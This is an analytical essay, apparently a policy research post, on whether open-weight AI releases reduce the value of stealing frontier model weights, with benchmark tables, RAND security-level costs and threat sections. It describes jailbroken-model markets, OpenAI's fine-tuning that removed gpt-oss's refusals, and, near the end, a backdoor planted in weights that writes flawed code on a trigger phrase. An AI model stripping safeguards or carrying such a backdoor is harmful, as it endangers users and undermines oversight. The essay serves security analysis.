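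This may be changing as open-weight models improve. Axios reported that after GLM-5.2 came out in June, users of Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help with hacking. ThreatDown (2026) found a criminal market for both jailbroken access to frontier models and thousands of open models without guardrails. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reported the security company Flashpoint's finding that criminals were privately running custom models without guardrails, and that much of this activity had disappeared from public view. Forum posts may therefore understate how many criminals have stopped using closed models.

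### Stealing a model for ransom

Extortionists don't need to run what they steal. Mitchell describes attackers who took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish them. Another group took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, and tried to extort money from it. In May 2026, hackers stole source code from Mistral and threatened to leak it, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said it hadn't affected core systems or user data.

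The ransom a thief can demand depends on how much the owner would lose if the thief published the model, regardless of what the model is worth to the thief. A good free model reduces that loss, because customers who could switch to a leaked copy could already switch to the free one. But a leak would still embarrass the owner, and a healthcare company whose specialised model has no public equivalent would lose just as much. Open-weight models therefore reduce criminals' motive to steal weights for use or resale much more than their motive for extortion.

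A gang that steals a frontier model for ransom might do more harm than a spy agency that steals the same model, because the agency would want to keep its copy secret. The gang has to be willing to publish the model if the company doesn't pay, or companies won't believe its next threat.

### Terrorists and a leaked copy

Terrorists would probably be unable to steal a closed model themselves. Few groups come close to having the ten experienced professionals and million dollars that RAND puts in the middle of its scale, and an insider willing to help them would be hard to find. They can already get an open-weight model and remove its refusals, or get an account to use a closed one. The threat reports of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about spies and criminals, so there is little evidence of which models terrorists choose.

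Terrorist groups would not have stolen closed models anyway, so open weights don't replace any theft by them. Their gain from theft depends on how much a copy that somebody else stole and published would add to the open models they can already use. Such a copy would be less convenient than an official open-weight model. Many companies will run Kimi K3 for a customer, but a reputable host would presumably refuse stolen weights, so a terrorist group would have to find and operate its own chips. It could afford the few hundred dollars a day this would cost, but few such groups have someone who can get a new model working on several servers without documentation.

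In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the release of GLM-5.3 has since tested this prediction. He thinks GLM-5.3 is about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, yet he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its weights came out. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up an increase in attacks but not produced a new kind of disaster.

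In late October researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Lambert then wrote that he was nervous about his earlier claim, though he largely stood by it. GLM-5.3's release wasn't quite a fair test of a leak in April, which would have given companies such as Mozilla no time to repair their software. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, they had had more than four months to do so with Mythos Preview's help. The disclosures also include work by defenders, so they don't show how much damage attackers did.

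Lambert's argument is also only about hacking, and it applies poorly to biological weapons. If a closed model could really help a small group make such a weapon, a leak would be serious even if only one group in the world had the skill to use the model.

### People who leak on principle

Banerjee thought that activists might steal a model only if AI made attacking much easier than defending, and there are some signs that this is happening. Anthropic's September report describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys to attack several victims. According to the report, such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But an AI company is a much harder target than most, and none of the known leaks of language models involved breaking into one.

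In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, and within weeks volunteers had the smallest one running on laptops. The leak was valuable to hobbyists because even the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks in Meta's tests. But in July Meta published Llama 2, which was free for most commercial uses. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind less than five months before Meta did.

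The Mistral leak of January 2024 was similar. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer and said the file was a compressed version of an old model. The leaked model had 70 billion parameters and was better than most models then available to download. Less than three months later, Meta released a free Llama 3 model of the same size, which probably ended whatever lead the leaked model had.

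In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence about a model that never leaves its developer's data centres. The leaks also happened when good free models were scarce. Someone who believes that everyone should have access to capable AI can now point people to Kimi K3.1 Pro without committing a crime, so open-weight releases probably weaken this motive more than any other. They would do less to stop an employee who thinks the public should know about an unreleased model and wants to expose it.

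### Accounts as the main alternative to theft

The expected pattern is about right for capable states, but it overstates how much theft open-weight models prevent. A lone hacker who downloads GLM-5.3 would not have been able to break into Anthropic anyway. Alternatives to stealing a model might prevent thefts by states and the more capable criminals, but both groups have mostly used accounts on closed services instead.

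If so, better safeguards on those services push less capable attackers toward open-weight models, as they did with the man in Talos's logs, and give capable states more to gain from stealing weights. A developer that blocks dangerous requests more effectively should therefore expect more determined attempts to steal its weights. This is a reason to improve safeguards and weight security together, since weak safeguards would give the same abilities to many more people.

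The evidence on how attackers behave is also skewed towards closed models. Anthropic and Google see mainly what people do with their own models, and Talos collected its logs from computers running closed services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring. A state that ran stolen weights on its own chips would send no requests to any company, so the fact that nobody has caught a state doing this is only weak evidence that states don't want stolen weights.

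## What developers' own open releases do to their case for security

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have each published the weights of at least one capable model. That looks odd when such a company also says it must guard its weights against foreign intelligence agencies. A sceptic could put the charge of inconsistency like this:

1. Weights need protection from states only if someone with a copy could do serious harm or gain a large advantage.
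2. A responsible developer wouldn't publish weights that allowed either.
3. This developer has published capable weights.
4. So either the developer is irresponsible or its weights don't need protection from states.

The conclusion covers all of the developer's weights, but the third premise covers only the published ones. The sceptic therefore also has to show that the developer's closed models are hardly better than its open ones, and the gap varies between companies and over time. Moreover, an open release lowers the value of a stolen model only if the released model is better than the open models other developers have already published.

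### gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, and released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. The table lists their scores on Epoch AI's general index alongside those of other models from the same year.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Weights | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | January 31 | Closed | 141.6 | 138.8 to 147.9 |
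| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 28 | Open | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25 | Open | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 5 | Open | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |

OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored about 9 points below GPT-5, which the company kept closed, and roughly level with a model it had started selling six months earlier. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have had a lead of 4.2 points over Alibaba's Qwen3, the best open-weight model in the table. Releasing gpt-oss didn't reduce that lead, because gpt-oss scored below Qwen3.

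The intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt. If gpt-oss's true score were 148.0, the top of its interval, and the other scores were right, its release would have cut the thief's lead from 4.2 points to 2. The intervals for gpt-oss and GPT-5 also overlap slightly, but this doesn't mean the models were equally good.

In one respect, OpenAI gave away more with gpt-oss than the model's score suggests. Its file is only about 61 gigabytes, so it runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while Qwen3 has twice as many weights. It may have been the best model available to someone with just one such chip, though that person could hardly have run a stolen GPT-5.

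An open release can also give a thief clues to the architecture of a closed model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss's layers, its compressed number format and how it marks off messages, and OpenAI also published working code. If OpenAI's closed models share some of these features, a thief would have less of their design to reconstruct. Releasing a smaller open model might therefore make it slightly more important to guard the larger closed one.

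### What OpenAI's fine-tuning study found

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers had usually reported only how often a new open-weight model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. They point out that refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so they retrained gpt-oss themselves.

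OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

The biology version was trained to search the web, answer biology questions and find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory instructions. It performed much better than the released version, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On long written questions about biological threats, it beat the baseline for human experts, whereas the released version scored zero because it refused them all. But it was worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's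 own biology tests, and averaged about the same as o3 on four tests run with SecureBio.

The hacking version hardly improved. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, and it scored three percentage points below o3 on a separate set of professional-level puzzles. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

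Most of the failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Z.ai later saw much larger gains when it trained the stronger model behind GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, so the result probably reflects gpt-oss's weaknesses more than the limits of fine-tuning.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached "High", the company's threshold for a model that could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open-weight models could already do in biology, and the answer changed during the study.

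At first the main comparison was with the updated R1, which the retrained gpt-oss beat by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI compared them too and found them good enough that gpt-oss no longer advanced open-weight models significantly. A few weeks earlier, the same model might have looked like a significant advance. SecureBio had already finished its work, so the comparison with the newer models depends on OpenAI's own tests.

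Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models and gave most of them no web browser, so those models could probably have done better than their scores show. That makes it more likely that gpt-oss added little. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the study, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called most urgent.

Wallace and colleagues warn developers not to rely on such comparisons alone, because many small steps could add up to a dangerous model. They also expect that even small open-weight models may reach "High" if progress continues. The finding that gpt-oss was below "High" doesn't depend on a changing comparison, but it may not last either, because it applies to the training methods of August 2025 and OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone finds better methods.

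### Gemma, Muse Spark and Ergo

Google publishes small models called Gemma and keeps its much larger Gemini models closed. Gemma 4, from April 2026, has 31 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Epoch AI gives it no score on the index, but releasing a model of that size is very unlikely to give away most of what a thief would want from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 156.6. Gemma therefore does little to weaken Google's case for security either.

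Meta has changed its policy on releasing weights more than once. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark's weights secret and offered the model only through its own service. Twelve days later Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Muse Spark scores 155.1 (interval 151.5 to 163.7), so Meta was then protecting a lead of only 3.5 points over a free model. At 2 points a month, that lead lasts less than two months.

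By December 2026 Amazon was comparing its own models with the open-weight model Muse Spark Open, so Meta had apparently resumed publishing some weights. This may be the return to open weights by "a major US lab" that Mozilla reported in September.

Amazon's release is more relevant to the value of stealing closed models. On December 1, 2026, the company published Ergo, a model for software work and other long tasks. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on several tests, including a set of software tasks it had kept out of Ergo's training data.

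| Model | Weights | Amazon's software tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8% | 67.9% |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 28.1% | 1.0% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free, so before Ergo a thief who wanted Opus 5.5 for this kind of software work stood to gain about 27 points. Ergo reduced that to about 20, though Amazon designed and ran the software test itself, which is a reason to treat the reduction with some caution. Ergo is behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the science tasks, and in general ability by Raschka's measure, so it didn't reduce what a thief would gain there. Muse Spark Open was well behind both models and didn't reduce the gain on either test.

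If Ergo is Amazon's best model, a thief would gain little by stealing another model Amazon has trained. Amazon would still need strong security because it also runs Anthropic's closed Claude models for customers in its own data centres. The same applies to any cloud company that hosts other developers' closed models, even if it publishes every model it trains.

### Where the charge holds

A developer's case for security is weakest when it publishes its best model. Once Moonshot or Z.ai has done that, it has no secret weights of great value until its next model is ready. Even a company that keeps some models closed can be in this position. In September 2025, Alibaba offered its trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only as a service, but Epoch AI scores it at 144.9, slightly below the smaller Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released openly in July. Judging by the scores alone, stealing Qwen3-Max would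 have given a thief no more capability than downloading the July model, though Qwen3-Max's score has an unusually wide uncertainty interval and the model may have been better than its score indicates.

A company that releases its models' weights still has something to protect before publication. When Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test them, theft would have defeated the purpose of the delay. But two weeks of secrecy can't justify years of spending on security against state attackers, unless the company might decide after its tests not to publish at all.

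The charge also has some force against a company that publishes a model just below its own danger threshold. OpenAI came fairly close to this with gpt-oss. The version retrained for biology matched o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, on SecureBio's tests. By July, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. So with retraining, the published model was perhaps only a few months of progress below a level that OpenAI thought needed much stronger safeguards.

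A developer can still consistently publish only the models below a capability threshold and guard those above it. But the tests that place a model above or below the threshold have a good deal of error, and attackers can improve a model after it is published. If a published model turns out to be above the threshold, guarding a slightly better one achieves little.

Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to it. It may still be spending more on security than its models' extra ability over free ones justifies.

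### Current protection at OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at SL3, which is well below what it takes to keep out a state like China. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that fixing this could cost the companies heavily.

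Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Outside assessments could be too harsh or too lenient. But by Faisal's account, Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its security wasn't good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine software flaws nobody else knows about. It said no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

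Opus 4 no longer seems worth such protection. It scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, while Qwen3, which has been free to download since July 2025, scores 145.8. Anthropic worries more about particular dangers than about general ability, so a free model with a higher average score isn't a perfect substitute for Opus 4. Still, Anthropic's admission matters mostly for the models that came after Opus 4.

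CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in 2026 with the help of a rival's model. Getting into some part of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, so the episode doesn't disprove the SL3 rating. But SL3 is meant to stop a team of ten experienced professionals. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, a company that leaves its defences unchanged will gradually drop to a lower security level.

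The companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks that the companies could do much more, given what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to.

### The cost of levels 4 and 5

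Nobody has published a reliable price for SL4 or SL5. The best-known figure is Ladish's 2024 guess that SL5 would take a third of an AI company's budget, or about $3.3 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion. RAND's strongest class of attacker spends up to $1 billion on an operation over several years, so the defender could spend more each year than the attacker spends in total. A company would want to pay that much only for models whose theft would do exceptional damage.

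Strict security may hurt a company more by slowing its research than by using up money. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest to build better models. If security slows a company's research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress each year, and a rival three months behind catches up in two and a half years. A company that thinks it is the most careful developer might think losing its lead would be bad for safety too.

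Brundage proposes matching security to each model's sensitivity and developing tools that make protection less of a nuisance. One such tool is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted so that nothing outside it can read them. He reported that it didn't yet work at the size of a production model. He recommends that governments help pay for its development, and for published designs that let staff use and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it.

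The time needed is as uncertain as the price. Dean estimated one year with the government's full backing, while Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, attributed to RAND an estimate of five years of research. Five years from 2024 is 2029, about when the task force behind the SL5 standard wants companies to be ready.

Progress has been slow. In February 2024, Ladish made the informed guess that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Nearly three years later, the Financial Times' sources put two of the best-funded companies at or just below SL3, so they may have gained less than a full level. At one level every three years, they would reach SL5 at the end of 2032. The early guess and the recent reviews aren't strictly comparable, and higher levels are harder to reach, but much larger budgets and help from AI could speed up progress.

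### Paying now for a gap in 2029

A company that starts on SL5 today will be protecting the models it has in about 2029, when the work is finished. Open-weight models will have caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra long before then. The current lag of a few months matters mainly as evidence, though not very good evidence, of how large the gap will be when the protection is ready.

A developer can stop publishing weights with its next model, as Meta did with Muse Spark, but secure buildings and chips take years to develop. Alibaba already sells some models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same with their best models, a year later closed models could be a year ahead of open ones instead of a few months. Companies that had counted on a small gap would then have no time to catch up on security.

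As a hypothetical example, suppose a company spends $10 billion a year. It thinks there is a 20% chance that within five years it will have a model whose theft would do $100 billion of harm beyond what open-weight models allow. Strong security would reduce the chance of theft from 80% to 40%, so the expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.4 × $100 billion, or $8 billion. Running the whole company at SL5 from the start would take a third of the budget for five years, or nearly $17 billion, so it wouldn't be worth it.

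The company could instead spend 5% of its budget on the slowest preparations, or $2.5 billion over five years, and pay for full security only if the dangerous model arrived, say for the last two years. If the model has a 20% chance of arriving, full security adds about $1.3 billion to the expected cost. If the protection worked as well as before, the company would get $8 billion of expected benefit for less than $4 billion. At a 5% chance, however, the expected benefit falls to $2 billion, which is less than the cost of the preparations alone.

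Other people would bear most of the $100 billion in losses, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little. Ladish thought commercial incentives would be enough to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4, but not to SL5. Someone who accepts the example therefore has a reason to want the government to pay for part of the preparations or require them, as Neuberger suggests for security in general.

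### Tampering and sabotage

Good security also protects a model from people who want to change it or switch it off. An intruder might alter the training data or the weights so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then writes code with a hidden flaw. The hackers who broke into SolarWinds tampered with that company's software in a similar way. Open-weight models don't lessen this danger, because the intruder wants to reach the people who already trust the closed model.

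Developers that release all their models openly also face the danger of tampering. Anyone who downloads a model can check that the file matches the one the developer posted, but this check won't detect changes somebody made before then. Moonshot therefore has good reason to keep intruders out of its training systems, even though it gives away the finished weights.

Sabotage may be cheaper than either theft or tampering. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a 2025 report warning that relatively inexpensive attacks could disable the leading AI data centres for months. A rival state that could already download a nearly equal model might see more advantage in slowing the leader than in copying it.

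RAND's levels measure protection against theft, so a high rating wouldn't guarantee protection against tampering or sabotage. Vetting staff and keeping the most important computers off the internet help against all three. A limit on how fast data can leave the system is much more specialised, because it can slow a thief who needs to copy terabytes, but someone who wants to corrupt a model may need to send in only a small amount of data. A company that expects open-weight models to keep up with its own could reasonably put off measures like that limit and spend first on those that also protect against tampering and sabotage.
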